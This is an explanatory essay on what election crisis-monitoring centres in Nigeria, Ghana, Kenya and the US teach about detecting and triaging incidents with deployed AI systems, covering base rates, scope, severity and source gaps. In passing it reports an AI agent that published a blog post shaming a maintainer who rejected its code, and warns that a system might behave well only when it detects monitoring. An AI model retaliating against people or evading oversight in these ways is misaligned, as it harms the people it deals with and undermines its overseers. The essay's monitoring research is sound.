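# What election crisis monitoring teaches about detecting and responding to AI incidents

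## How election monitoring centres work, and why AI monitoring resembles them

An election monitoring centre is a team that reads social-media posts and messages from the public while people vote. Its members pick out the few that describe a real problem, check them, and pass them to someone who can act, such as the electoral commission or the police. They work from a room full of laptops, unlike the older kind of election observer, who visits polling stations. Volunteers and researchers have run these centres in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the United States since 2011.

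Organisations that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems have a similar task. Very large numbers of people use chatbots and AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps). A small share of that use goes wrong, and somebody has to find the cases that matter and report them to someone with the power to intervene.

Monitors distinguish reports from incidents. A report is one incoming item, such as a tweet that a polling station in Accra has not opened or a user's complaint about a chatbot's advice. An incident is the event behind it, at a given time and place or in a given AI system. Forty tweets about the same closed polling station would be forty reports of one incident.

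### From Kenya to Atlanta

The history starts with Kenya's 2007 election, when contested results set off two months of violence in which more than 1,000 people died, and the government shut down much of the media. *WhatsApp for Monitoring and Response during Critical Events* (Moreno, Garrison and Bhat, 2017) traces the web platform Ushahidi to that period. Ushahidi gathers reports from text messages, tweets and its own site and puts them on a map.

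Nigeria's Social Media Tracking Centre of April 2011 combined such software with a staffed room. According to Asuni and Farris's *Tracking Social Media*, its organisers conceived, funded and staffed it within the ten days before the first vote. Volunteers brought their own laptops to a rented hotel suite in Abuja, and a budget of two million naira paid for rooms, food and phone cards. The founders' first aim was to record how Nigerians used social media during the election for research, because they expected the real-time data to be lost before anyone held a review. The centre soon also forwarded confirmable reports of irregularities, and eventually of violence, to the Nigerian authorities, according to Georgia Tech's *Crowdsourcing Democracy Through Social Media* (2011).

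The centre first used Ushahidi for maps and a program called Sweeper to gather posts. In the later rounds of voting, tweets arrived at 50 a second and Sweeper could not keep up. Amara Nwankpa, the IT professional who led the volunteers, worked with a Georgia Tech laboratory on a replacement called Aggie, which collected content from about 20 sources and sorted it by keyword as it arrived.

It is hard to establish how much good the early centres did. *Tweet to trust* (2013), a case study of the 2011 elections in Nigeria and Liberia, draws on the views of participants, who thought social media had made the process more open and less tense. These impressions don't measure how much violence or fraud was averted. Thomas Smyth, then a doctoral student on the Georgia Tech team, said in 2011 that established observer organisations feared unreliable citizen reports would taint their data.

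The Election Integrity Partnership formed in 2020 because no US government agency had an explicit mandate to monitor and correct false claims about voting, and local election officials had no central place to report the ones they found. The Stanford Internet Observatory had funded four students as interns at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and they brought the problem back to Stanford. The Election Integrity Partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021) dates the formal start to 26 July 2020, 100 days before the election. Stanford joined with the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the analytics company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. The four worked under good-faith agreements, without a joint legal entity, and had about 120 analysts at the peak. Their dealings with government and social-media companies later became the subject of a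 long political dispute.

In 2024, Georgia Tech returned to the Aggie model in its home city, Atlanta, working with The BLK+Cross, a community-engagement organisation. They concentrated on Fulton County, where false accusations against poll workers had circulated since 2020. Between 4 and 6 November, 49 volunteers, 26 from the university and 23 from the community, read nearly 30,000 posts, according to Georgia Tech and The BLK+Cross' *WTVATL Final Report 2024* (2024). Michael Best, whose team had built Aggie, said in Georgia Tech's (2024) announcement that he hoped the work would also yield methods for use elsewhere.

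### Two ways to organise the work

The clearest example of an Aggie centre is the one Pen Plus Bytes, a Ghanaian civil-society group, ran for Ghana's 2016 election. It operated from the morning before the vote to the evening after. Aggie collected posts that matched chosen keywords and hashtags, along with news feeds and public Facebook pages, and showed them in a running list.

The tracking team read the list and opened an incident in Aggie when it found a relevant report with enough detail to act on. The veracity team then tried to verify the incident by asking the original source for more information while also seeking confirmation from the traditional media or a colleague inside an official body. Once an incident was confirmed, the escalation team passed it on. A management team set up the centre and dealt with partner institutions.

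The colleagues inside official bodies formed the embedded team. An embedded representative belongs to the centre but sits with an organisation that may have to respond to incidents, passes verified incidents to it and helps it deal with them. Moreno and colleagues list four representatives in 2016: one at the National Election Security Task Force, one at the Electoral Commission and two with a coalition of domestic election observers.

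WatchTheVoteATL's *Social Media Monitoring Training for the US General Election* (2024), the slides for Atlanta's volunteers, includes a case from Ghana's 2012 election. Just before noon on polling day, the centre picked up a report that chaos had stopped the voting at a station in greater Accra. The team asked its representative at police headquarters, where nobody had heard about it. The police investigated and learned that the trouble had begun when voters jumped the queue. They alerted the task force, which sent reinforcements, and voting resumed peacefully. The organisers chose this case themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often things went this well. The representative at police headquarters helped to confirm the incident and started the response in the same exchange, so the teams did not work in strict sequence.

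The Partnership organised its work around tickets. A ticket is the record in which a team tracks one case from intake to closure. An analyst could open one, and so could an outside partner with an email to a tip line. Each ticket then moved through three tiers:

- *Detection.* Tier 1 analysts archived the material, decided whether it fell within the Partnership's scope, looked for an existing fact-check and suggested a priority.
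- *Assessment.* Tier 2, made up of senior analysts from the four organisations, worked out where a claim had started and how it was spreading, and looked for signs of coordination or foreign interference.
- *Mitigation.* Tier 3 managers decided whom to tell. They could bring in a social-media platform, contact partners in government, ask for a public blog post, hold the ticket for further watching or close it.

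One ticket began on 13 October 2020, when a civil-society partner sent in a Facebook post with well-meant but misleading voting advice. A Tier 1 analyst found identical text on other accounts and platforms. A Tier 2 analyst tagged Facebook and Twitter so that each could judge the post against its own rules. The manager saw that the advice might confuse voters in several jurisdictions and added the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that connects election officials, to the ticket. A Tier 1 analyst followed the ticket until every platform had replied, then closed it.

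In Ghana, an incident was usually an event at a particular place, such as a polling station opening late or a stolen ballot box, and a police officer could go there. For the Partnership, it was usually a claim in circulation, which a platform could label or remove, or an official could correct. A team that monitors AI systems will see both kinds. An agent might delete a customer's files, which is a single event in one place, or a chatbot might repeat a faulty answer in thousands of conversations, so that the error spreads more like a rumour.

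### What it takes to watch a deployed AI system

The company that runs a deployed AI system holds much of the evidence about it. The company can log what users asked, what the system answered and what actions it took. It also runs automated monitors, which are classifiers or language models that read this material and flag some of it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs as they occur, slower classifiers that need more computation check whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of the accumulated logs look for failures that the real-time classifiers may miss. The Partnership's tiers worked in a similar way, with quick checks first and experts reviewing what remained.

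Other signals come from outside sources such as user complaints, findings by researchers and auditors, news stories, and public collections like the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone. In an analysis of generative-AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported a large share of incidents, 38.3 per cent. These were production incidents, so the share could be quite different for misuse or harmful conversations.

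*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the closest thing to an election centre for AI. The researchers looked for signs of scheming, by which they mean an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its developers or users do not share. They had no access to company logs, so they searched X for posts in which people shared screenshots or links of their exchanges with AI systems. They used language models to screen and score the posts, merged duplicates, and narrowed some 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents. These steps are close to what trackers do with Aggie. The paper proposes the method as an aid to emergency response, but the prototype stops at analysis. It has no embedded representatives and no fixed route to a responder, meaning a person or body that acts on an incident.

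AI incidents come in two main kinds. One is misuse, where a person uses a working system to do harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) includes among its test cases a campaign by Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, which used generative AI to mass-produce fake news articles. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered it without any data from the AI systems involved. The other kind is failure, where the system does something that neither its maker nor its user wanted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give their highest score to an agent that offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post to shame him. Some cases fit neither kind well, such as a conversation with an AI system that deepens a user's mental-health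 crisis even though the user meant no harm and the software ran normally.

Different problems need different responders. A developer can suspend an account, tighten a filter or withdraw a model, and a business whose product uses the model can switch off a feature. Police may have to act when someone is in danger. The European Union and California also require companies to report certain serious incidents to public authorities (in California, the Office of Emergency Services), but reporting an incident does not guarantee that the harm stops.

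For the general state of practice there is Rao, Keller and colleagues' *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published as NIST AI 800-4. The authors held three workshops with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended;
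- operations: whether the service stays up;
- human factors: how people and the system interact;
- security: whether the system withstands attack and misuse;
- compliance: whether it meets laws and rules;
- large-scale impacts: what it does to people more widely.

Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". Workshop participants raised very basic questions, including who should monitor and how often. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another found it unclear what the plan was once somebody had detected an anomaly. An election centre has to settle these questions before polling day because it will have no time afterwards, which is much of why it is a useful example for AI. The workshops took place in spring 2025, and individual companies may have made progress since. The field as a whole had not settled these questions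 by mid-2026, when Sidhu and colleagues still listed the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements as a significant gap.

### Rare cases in a large stream

Three measures describe how hard the search is and how well it goes.

The base rate is the share of all reports that concern a real incident. In Ghana in 2016, monitors attached 584 of 300,517 reports to incidents, or about one in 500. This only approximates the base rate, because some of those incidents proved false and the monitors left about a quarter of the reports unread.

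Precision is the share of flagged items that are real incidents. If an automated monitor flags 100 conversations and 15 of them involve misuse, its precision is 15 per cent.

Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor flags. If 200 conversations involve misuse and the monitor flags 180 of them, its recall is 90 per cent.

A low base rate lowers precision, the share of flagged reports that are real, even when the filter is good. Suppose that 200 reports in 100,000 are real, which is close to the Ghanaian proportion, and that a filter catches 180 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,800. It will raise 998 false alarms, so only 180 / (180 + 998), or about 15 per cent, of the reports it passes to a human checker will be real. The same arithmetic applies to tweets about ballot boxes and conversations with a chatbot.

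### Where the two tasks match and where they differ

| | Election monitoring centre | Monitoring of a deployed AI system | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A few real incidents in a large stream | A few real incidents in a large stream | Yes |
| Checking | Reports may be false, exaggerated or duplicated | The same, and a flag may be a classifier's mistake | Yes |
| Response | Depends on someone outside the team | Often depends on another team, company or authority | Mostly |
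| Time | A fixed date and a short, intense period | Continuous operation | No |
| Material | Mostly public posts | Mostly private logs | No |
| Who watches | Mostly outside observers | Mostly the operator itself | No |
| Who may evade | People who spread falsehoods on purpose | People who misuse the system, and possibly the system | Partly |

Because votes have fixed dates, the election centres could rely on volunteers for three days at a time and work out of a hotel suite. A company whose chatbot runs all year cannot staff its monitoring that way, but it gets far more practice. Nigeria held its votes in several rounds that April, and Asuni and Farris report that the centre and its partners worked better with each one. A company that monitors continuously could improve in the same way every week, provided that somebody reviews the results.

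Private logs are better evidence than posts because an operator that doubts a complaint can read the conversation, while the Ghanaian veracity team had to ask other people. But users did not write those conversations for a monitor to read, and outsiders usually cannot see them. The centre in Ghana also monitored some private conversations, following 35 closed WhatsApp groups after asking their administrators for access.

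The observer's position probably matters most. A tracking centre had no power of its own and needed its embedded representatives to get anything done. An AI company can often act on its own finding within minutes, but it also has reasons not to look closely for problems or disclose them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on the use of public sources to detect loss of control over AI, argues that investigators should treat companies' safety publications like any interested party's account of itself. Ghana had both official and independent monitors in 2016, when the Electoral Commission and the security task force ran their own monitoring teams alongside the independent centre.

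Election monitors also face evasion, because some people spread falsehoods on purpose and try not to look coordinated. With AI, the monitored system may itself respond to being watched, which is a new difficulty. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that a system could behave well when it detects monitoring and differently when it does not.

No published study appears to have directly tested the comparison between election monitoring and AI monitoring, though some work is related. *Signals in the Noise* recommends secondments between open-source investigators and AI safety organisations. These resemble the embedded team, but they are meant to share skills rather than pass on reports of live incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that useful monitoring methods from outside AI may be going unnoticed.

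In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues took a model of successive phases from epidemic surveillance and tested it on incidents with self-driving cars, for which California's mandatory reports provide an independent check. The phases they inferred from the AI Incident Database alone agreed with the official data barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Experts who read the same data found shifts that the statistics had missed. Nobody has yet run a comparable test of an election centre's methods inside an AI company, so the case for borrowing them rests on inference.

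## Deciding in advance what counts as an incident and where to look

Before an election monitoring centre starts work, it has to decide which problems to cover, what each record will represent, how to rank records by urgency, and which sources to read. The Election Integrity Partnership settled its workflow on 2 September 2020 and began collecting data the next day. Some of its choices worked well, but others added to its analysts' workload in the busiest week.

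### Scope

The Partnership set out to detect attempts to keep people from voting or to delegitimise the results, and to limit their effect. It turned this aim into four categories:

- *Procedural interference:* false or misleading information about how the election works, such as a wrong date or bad advice on signing a postal ballot.
- *Participation interference:* content that deters people from voting, such as a threat or a false report of long queues.
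- *Fraud:* content that encourages people to cheat, such as an offer to buy votes.
- *Delegitimisation of results:* claims of fraud or malpractice with inaccurate or missing evidence.

The Partnership excluded remarks about candidates' character or conduct, and it did not try to debunk political falsehoods in general. When a partner organisation reported something out of scope, analysts told the partner and closed the ticket.

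The Partnership tied its categories to what social-media companies could act on. It used them to compare the election policies of 15 platforms, and its analysts tagged a platform on a ticket only if the content appeared to break that platform's published rules. Some in-scope tickets therefore had no platform to act on them.

Of the 639 in-scope tickets, 72 per cent concerned delegitimisation, 21 per cent procedural interference and 15 per cent participation interference (a ticket could have several labels). Only five concerned fraud. The category's name probably caused confusion, because a post alleging that somebody else had committed fraud belonged under delegitimisation. After the election, two people coded each ticket and a third settled their disagreements. "Fraud" was among the labels the coders disagreed on most, so the Partnership defined it more clearly and recoded every ticket for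 it. The final tally also added labels for calls to action and premature claims of victory to the original four. If two people had independently sorted a few dozen old cases in August, they might have discovered the unclear label before the election.

Any scope also leaves some harm uncounted. The Institute of Development Studies' *Using Digital and Social Media to Monitor and Reduce Violence* (2017), a briefing on Kenya, warns that systems built for early warning of political crises may not routinely capture domestic or criminal violence, even though gender-based violence often accompanies wider unrest. Similarly, an AI company that watches only for attackers may overlook harm its system does to ordinary users.

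The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has proposed common definitions for AI. According to Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
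- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not done so. Near misses count as hazards. For example, it is an incident if an agent deletes a customer's only copy of some files, but a hazard if a permission check stops the attempt.

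When voters jumped the queue at a polling station in Greater Accra in 2012, the election monitoring centre acted on the report before anyone knew whether people would get hurt. The OECD would class much of what such a centre calls an incident as a hazard. An AI team that wants to prevent harm should record both hazards and incidents, and note on each record whether the harm has happened.

The definition of a hazard is hard to apply because "could plausibly" covers a great deal. Perset and Aranda include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, so almost any known weakness might qualify. One workable rule would be to open a ticket only when something has happened, such as a blocked action or an attempted misuse, and to leave known weaknesses to the people who assess the system's risks.

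Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sorts cases by what people were trying to do. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence campaigns, fraud, surveillance, work on conventional weapons, the misuse of biology, and distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train another. A phishing site that has not yet caught anyone would count as a cyber operation on this list and as a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Distillation mainly hurts Anthropic itself, so the list serves the company's interests as well as the public's. The report comes from the team that pursues attackers, so all seven areas are forms of misuse. A case in which a chatbot misleads a user about medicine would not fit any of them.

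Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* notes that security teams usually classify incidents by loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. An incident in which a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions doesn't fit any of these categories, so staff file it under a generic label that doesn't show how serious it is. Microsoft recommends new categories for content-safety violations, manipulation of the model, exposure of training data and misuse through ordinary language. It also warns that more categories complicate triage and that staff need training to keep up with them.

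It would make sense to record activities and harms in separate fields, because they are useful to different people. A reviewer can recognise a phishing kit on the screen, while a regulator will want to know who was harmed. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria for what to include. Some of their workshop participants did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw.

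### What one record stands for

A Partnership ticket could cover one post, an idea or hundreds of links. Analysts often opened a ticket for a single post, which made the first check quick. One ticket dealt with a Google advertisement that falsely accused a Florida official of voter fraud. Another covered every copy, on every platform, of a meme about how to disguise oneself, apparently for a violent rally.

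Single-post tickets worked less well for stories that outlasted any one post. The Partnership distinguished between an event (such as felt-tip pens bleeding through ballot papers), the burst of discussion that follows it, and a narrative, which is the larger story into which people fit a series of events. In what became known as Sharpiegate, people claimed that voters had to use Sharpie pens that would invalidate their ballots. Narratives like this could fade and then resurface in many places at once. Analysts then had to find the earlier tickets and merge or link them, which was laborious and risked losing data. They were also short of time, since the Partnership logged 269 tickets in the two months to 1 November and another 240 in the next three days.

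The number of tickets is also a poor measure of the problem's size, since one ticket might be about a post that hardly anyone saw and another about a story that had spread across the country.

AI operators can easily make the same choice, because their logs are divided into conversations and an automated monitor can score each one separately. A single conversation can look harmless when the harm is visible only across an agent's whole run, an account's history or several accounts.

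**An agent's run.** System administrators list the users on a network, copy log-in keys and compress folders as part of their jobs. An intruder who does these things one after another is stealing data. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The median actor used 16 techniques. The most dangerous actor, which ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, used 30. Dozens of medium-risk actors used about as many, and several low-risk actors used more.

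The campaign stood out because its operators had built software that let an AI agent carry out successive stages of an attack and decide for itself what to probe next. People set the aims and directed the final theft of data. A reviewer who counted techniques, or read each step alone, would have had little reason to prioritize this case. The researchers picked accounts they already had plenty of detail on, so their work doesn't show how many such campaigns went unnoticed.

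One incident can involve several accounts. Anthropic describes groups of data thieves that seemed unconnected, each with its own tools and methods. Investigators compared the groups' methods and aims and concluded that they were all part of one extortion operation. If the company had treated each account as a separate case, it could have closed them all without seeing how large the operation was.

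The same thieves stole keys that gave their victims' software access to AI models, and used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An AI provider's records would normally show such traffic under the customer's name, mixed with the customer's own. The provider should still disable the key, but it should warn the customer and issue a new key instead of banning them.

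Linking accounts is also getting harder. Anyone can now download attack software that automates much of an intrusion, so unrelated criminals may use nearly the same tools. Anthropic reports that technical skill no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation. Linking two accounts because their methods are similar could therefore get an innocent customer banned. Following an agent from one company's service to another's is harder still. Identifiers for agents would help, but Rao and colleagues found that they are not yet standardised.

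For failures, it usually makes sense to count each fault in a particular version of a model as one incident. If ten unconnected people complain that a chatbot gave them the same wrong dose for a medicine, the team has ten reports of one incident.

The Partnership's experience suggests keeping records small, because small records are quick to open, but linking each one to a larger case from the start. If every record has searchable fields for the account, the agent's run, the model version and the product, an analyst can regroup hundreds of them with one query. The Partnership's analysts had to do much of this regrouping by hand.

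### How severe, and how far it could spread

The Partnership's first-tier analysts suggested a high, medium or low severity for each ticket, considering both how risky the content was in itself and how far it had spread. A false voting date could do real damage in a small town even with very few shares.

The intake form gave analysts rough guidelines for rating spread. "Reach" was low for up to 10 engagements (such as likes, shares and comments), medium up to 500, high up to 1,000 and viral above that. "Velocity" recorded whether reach was static, growing steadily, growing exponentially or falling.

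When the Partnership analysed its tickets after the election, it used much wider bands, with low meaning under 1,000 engagements and high starting at 100,000. A post with 2,000 shares would have been classed as viral at intake and medium in the final analysis. The difference is reasonable, because a triage team needs to notice a rumour while it is still small, whereas a later review compares cases whose outcome is known. Most tickets concerned content that did not spread widely. Only 15 per cent of those on delegitimisation and 11 per cent of those on procedural interference reached the high band.

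A fault in an AI model spreads differently. A rumour needs people to pass it on, which gives monitors some time. A faulty version of a model can affect everyone who uses it from the day of its release, without any of them telling anyone else. The number of complaints is then a poor guide to severity. A better one would be the number of users on the same model version who are likely to set off the fault:

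faulty answers per day = relevant requests per day × share of those requests that the model gets wrong

Suppose people send two million requests a day to one version of a chatbot, one request in 1,000 is about the dose of a medicine, and the model gets 2 per cent of these wrong. That makes 2,000 requests about doses and 40 wrong answers a day. The company might receive a single complaint, which would put the case near the bottom of the Partnership's scale.

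AI incidents also have an equivalent of velocity. Exposure grows if the company is still moving users to the new version, or if other businesses are building products on it. In a case of misuse, a method for getting round the safeguards may spread, so the team would want to know whether people are sharing it.

No scale described here counts users on a model version, but the published guidance supports the reasoning. Microsoft points out that a gap in a safety classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first. It advises companies to judge severity by the system's field of use, the population affected and the nature of the content, as well as the number of records. Wrong medical guidance is worse than wrong trivia, even if the model makes both mistakes equally often.

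The OECD's definitions also allow for accumulation. For Perset and Aranda, an incident is serious if it involves one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a serious violation of rights;
- serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

They say that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one, so 40 wrong doses a day might qualify even if each did little damage. They rank an AI disaster above a serious incident because it disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. They set no numerical thresholds and expect jurisdictions to judge seriousness differently. An operator that wants its day and night shifts to grade cases alike has to choose its own numbers.

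Guru and colleagues published a score for misuse from 0 to 100, divided into low, medium, high and critical tiers. Up to 35 points are for the threat, including the actor's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more are for how much the model could help with the harm and through what kind of interface, and up to 30 are for actual or potential impact. The score covers an actor's activity across Anthropic's products, so it doesn't depend on any single conversation looking alarming.

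The share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the study to 56 per cent in the second, though the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Their results are also partly circular. For example, actors who used AI to move from machine to machine inside a network had unusually high scores, but the scoring gives that technique a heavy weight. And although coding tools and programmatic access earn more points than a chat window, the researchers found no statistical difference in risk between people who used them and people who used chat. A team that borrows the score should check whether each component helps to separate dangerous cases from minor ones.

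This score would not work for the wrong doses, because there is no attacker whose intent could be graded. An operator probably needs to grade misuse by actor and faults by exposure, with a shared top level for anything that could plausibly kill someone. That level should include hazards. Perset and Aranda define a serious hazard by the harm that could follow, so a blocked attack on a hospital's systems can rank above a small fraud that succeeded.

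### What each source misses

Researchers from the Institute of Development Studies and the University of Sussex used an automated search to collect public tweets about unrest around Kenya's 2017 elections. They compared the tweets with reports recorded by the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED), which tracks political violence. Those reports came mainly from newspapers and newswires.

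The early results favoured Twitter. In the Institute of Development Studies' *Using social media for monitoring violence in Kenya's elections* (2017), reports appeared an average of 1.4 days after an event on Twitter and 3.5 days after it in traditional media. Just over 50 per cent of Twitter reports and 49 per cent of traditional media reports appeared on the same day as the event, so the gap in the averages came from the later reports.

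A year later, the Institute of Development Studies' *Using digital media for real-time violence monitoring and response* (2018) reported no significant general difference in speed between Twitter and traditional media. The team's full study, as summarised in ACLED's *Comparing ‘New’ and ‘Old’ Media Crisis Monitoring in Kenya’s Unprecedented Elections* (2020), found that traditional media were faster overall and Twitter was faster only in the period immediately around the elections. The figures of 1.4 and 3.5 days are too preliminary to use as a general measure of the two sources' speed.

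The geographical difference was more stable. In the early data, 63 per cent of Twitter reports concerned urban areas, compared with 53 per cent of traditional media reports. The final study also found that Twitter covered the capital and wealthier areas more heavily, while traditional media covered rural areas more. Both sources miss violence that nobody reported. The comparison also left out WhatsApp, which had an estimated 10 million users in Kenya when Twitter had 2.2 million. In response to the comparison, ACLED added selected Twitter and Facebook accounts run by sources it trusted to its regular coverage of Kenya.

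The Partnership found a similar bias in its own work. Twitter appeared in 77 per cent of its tickets, Facebook in 46 per cent and TikTok in 8 per cent, while Parler, 4chan and Telegram each appeared in fewer than 5 per cent. The Partnership warned readers not to conclude that most misinformation was on Twitter. Twitter and Facebook were among the platforms that gave outside software reasonably easy access to posts, and Parler was harder to observe. The Partnership excluded Snapchat because posts there soon disappear.

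The data also depended on who sent in reports. Washington was the third most frequently targeted state in the tickets, after Pennsylvania and Michigan, though it was not a swing state. Election officials submitted many of the state-specific tickets through the Center for Internet Security, and some states sent many reports while others sent few or none. A state may have had no tickets because it had no problems or because no official reported them.

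An AI company has more sources than an election centre did. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its own detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. What each kind of source is likely to miss is largely a matter of inference:

| Source | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's logs | Misuse and faults, including faults that users don't notice | Traffic the operator doesn't keep, and models that run elsewhere |
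| User complaints | Errors that users recognise | Wrong answers that sound right |
| Public posts | Strange behaviour, especially just after a release | Private harm, and users who don't post |
| News and incident databases | Harm that interests journalists | Common, minor harm |
| Victims and outside investigators | Damage that appears outside the AI system | Cases in which nobody suspects AI |

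Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues confirmed one of these weaknesses when they complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The Kenyan result suggests another weakness, which is that public posts may give the quickest warning in the week a company releases a new model, when thousands of people are trying it, but be much less useful in an ordinary month.

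Even logs have gaps. Microsoft notes that standard security monitoring doesn't record unusual patterns in a model's outputs or shifts in a classifier's confidence. Privacy settings limit the logs further, so a company has to decide before an incident what it may keep.

A developer also sees little of what happens in products that other companies build on its model. It may receive a request without knowing whether the answer will go to a doctor, a child or another program. It learns how people use such a product only if the company that built the product monitors its use and passes the information on. Businesses that use AI lack information too. Some participants told Rao and colleagues that they could not see what outside applications did with their data, and others did not know which systems their staff were using on personal devices.

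Downloadable models are the largest gap. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer receives no logs from that copy and has no account to suspend. Much like an outside election observer, the developer then has to rely on public posts, victims and investigators.

A team can do more about gaps in language coverage. The Partnership had analysts for Spanish and Chinese content, but it acknowledged that its data probably understated misinformation in languages not widely spoken in the United States. A chatbot's users may write in dozens of languages, most of which the review team cannot read, and automated monitors are more accurate in some languages than in others. The Partnership made each first-tier analyst responsible for a particular state or interest group, so that somebody was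 watching each one it had chosen. An AI operator could assign languages and products in the same way and list those that nobody covers, so that the team doesn't mistake a lack of reports from them for a lack of incidents.

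## Filtering a large stream down to the few reports that matter

In December 2016, Ghana's election monitoring centre ran for 54 hours, and its software, Aggie, collected 300,517 reports. Monitors read 226,405 of them, about 70 a minute, and attached 584 of them to 184 incidents. They read roughly 1,230 reports for every incident they opened.

Moreno and colleagues give the split by medium:

| Medium | Share attached to incidents | Number attached | Number collected |
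|---|---|---|---|
| News feeds | 0.84% | 4 | 474 |
| WhatsApp | 0.64% | 18 | 2,804 |
| Twitter | 0.21% | 535 | 249,556 |
| Facebook | 0.06% | 27 | 47,683 |
| All media | 0.19% | 584 | 300,517 |

News feeds and WhatsApp yielded the most useful reports per item, though their rates are based on only 4 and 18 reports. WhatsApp made up less than 1 per cent of the stream, but ten of the 184 incidents came from it alone. Twitter was mostly noise but supplied 92 per cent of the reports that monitors used. A centre with too few people to read everything could sensibly start with the small, high-yield sources, but it would still need to monitor Twitter.

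After the election, the researchers sorted the WhatsApp messages by hand. About 56 per cent added nothing to the monitoring, and another 21 per cent passed on election results. Only 55 messages, or 2 per cent, reported something a responder could act on or added details to such a report. That is about three times the share that monitors attached to incidents, so the monitors evidently missed some useful messages.

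The Atlanta centre worked with a smaller stream in 2024. According to Georgia Tech and The BLK+Cross' *Disrupt Disinfo Defend Democracy*, volunteers read nearly 30,000 "carefully curated" posts and identified 187 incidents, or one for every 160 posts. They escalated about 30 of these. (The text gives 30 and the table 29, of which 24 fell on 4–6 November.)

Atlanta found nearly eight times as many incidents per post read as Ghana. Its volunteers followed a single county and counted false claims online as incidents, while Ghana's monitors mostly looked for events at polling stations, so the higher rate doesn't mean that Atlanta's volunteers were better readers or that Fulton County had more trouble. The counts also don't show what share of real incidents either centre found, because nobody knows how many its collection missed.

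### Keywords, readers and classifiers

Some filtering happens when a team chooses Aggie's keywords, before anyone reads a post. Keywords take little effort to set up, and a team can see at once why the software picked up a given post. But somebody has to think of each word in advance, and a list drawn up before Sharpiegate is unlikely to have included "Sharpie". If a post doesn't match the list, it never reaches the centre, and no later step can recover it.

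Broad keywords bring in too many irrelevant posts. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) collected posts on X that contained both "election" and "2024". The search returned nearly 100,000 posts about the US election from all over the world, and an election official could have acted on few of them.

The Georgetown researchers Merivaki and Bris Moreno, who have tracked election-related posts since 2020, find that keywords can target specific concepts but that automated methods miss nuances in the posts. Human readers catch more of these nuances, but they need a structured procedure to label the same post the same way.

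The training slides from WatchTheVoteATL give a simple version of such a procedure. A post was relevant if it concerned both Fulton County and the election. Trackers looked for posts about voting logistics, irregularities, misconduct, results, violence and fraud. If they were unsure about a post, they asked a neighbour or a team leader, and marked it as relevant if they were still unsure. They applied the same rule to opening an incident. This rule favours recall over precision, which makes sense when another team will check whatever comes through.

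Readers can only judge what the software shows them. In Ghana, Aggie handed out the latest unread messages in batches of fifteen, so parts of one WhatsApp conversation could go to different trackers, none of whom saw all of it. Photos and voice messages arrived as a line of text giving only the file type, so the trackers had no way to evaluate these 292 messages.

The third option is a classifier, which is software that sorts reports into categories after learning from labelled examples or following written definitions. A classifier can process the whole stream, and fatigue doesn't affect it. But it may repeat the same mistake on every report with similar wording, whereas a group of people will make different mistakes. In 2017, Moreno and colleagues expected humans to keep the dominant role in filtering because regions, languages and local trends vary so much between elections.

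### How well classifiers read election reports

An early attempt used reports that the public sent to Uchaguzi, a version of Ushahidi, during Kenya's 2013 election. A data scientist trained a model on the words and word pairs in each report and its title. iRevolutions' *Automatically Classifying Crowdsourced Election Data* (2013), a post on the blog of project member Patrick Meier, put the model's accuracy at 91 per cent for reports of violence. Its recall was only 24.8 per cent, so it missed about three in four of those reports.

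Both figures can be true because most reports had nothing to do with violence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are about violence, and a model finds 25 of them and wrongly flags 15 others. It has sorted 910 reports correctly, an accuracy of 91 per cent. A model that flagged nothing would score 90 per cent. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless for judging how well a model finds rare reports.

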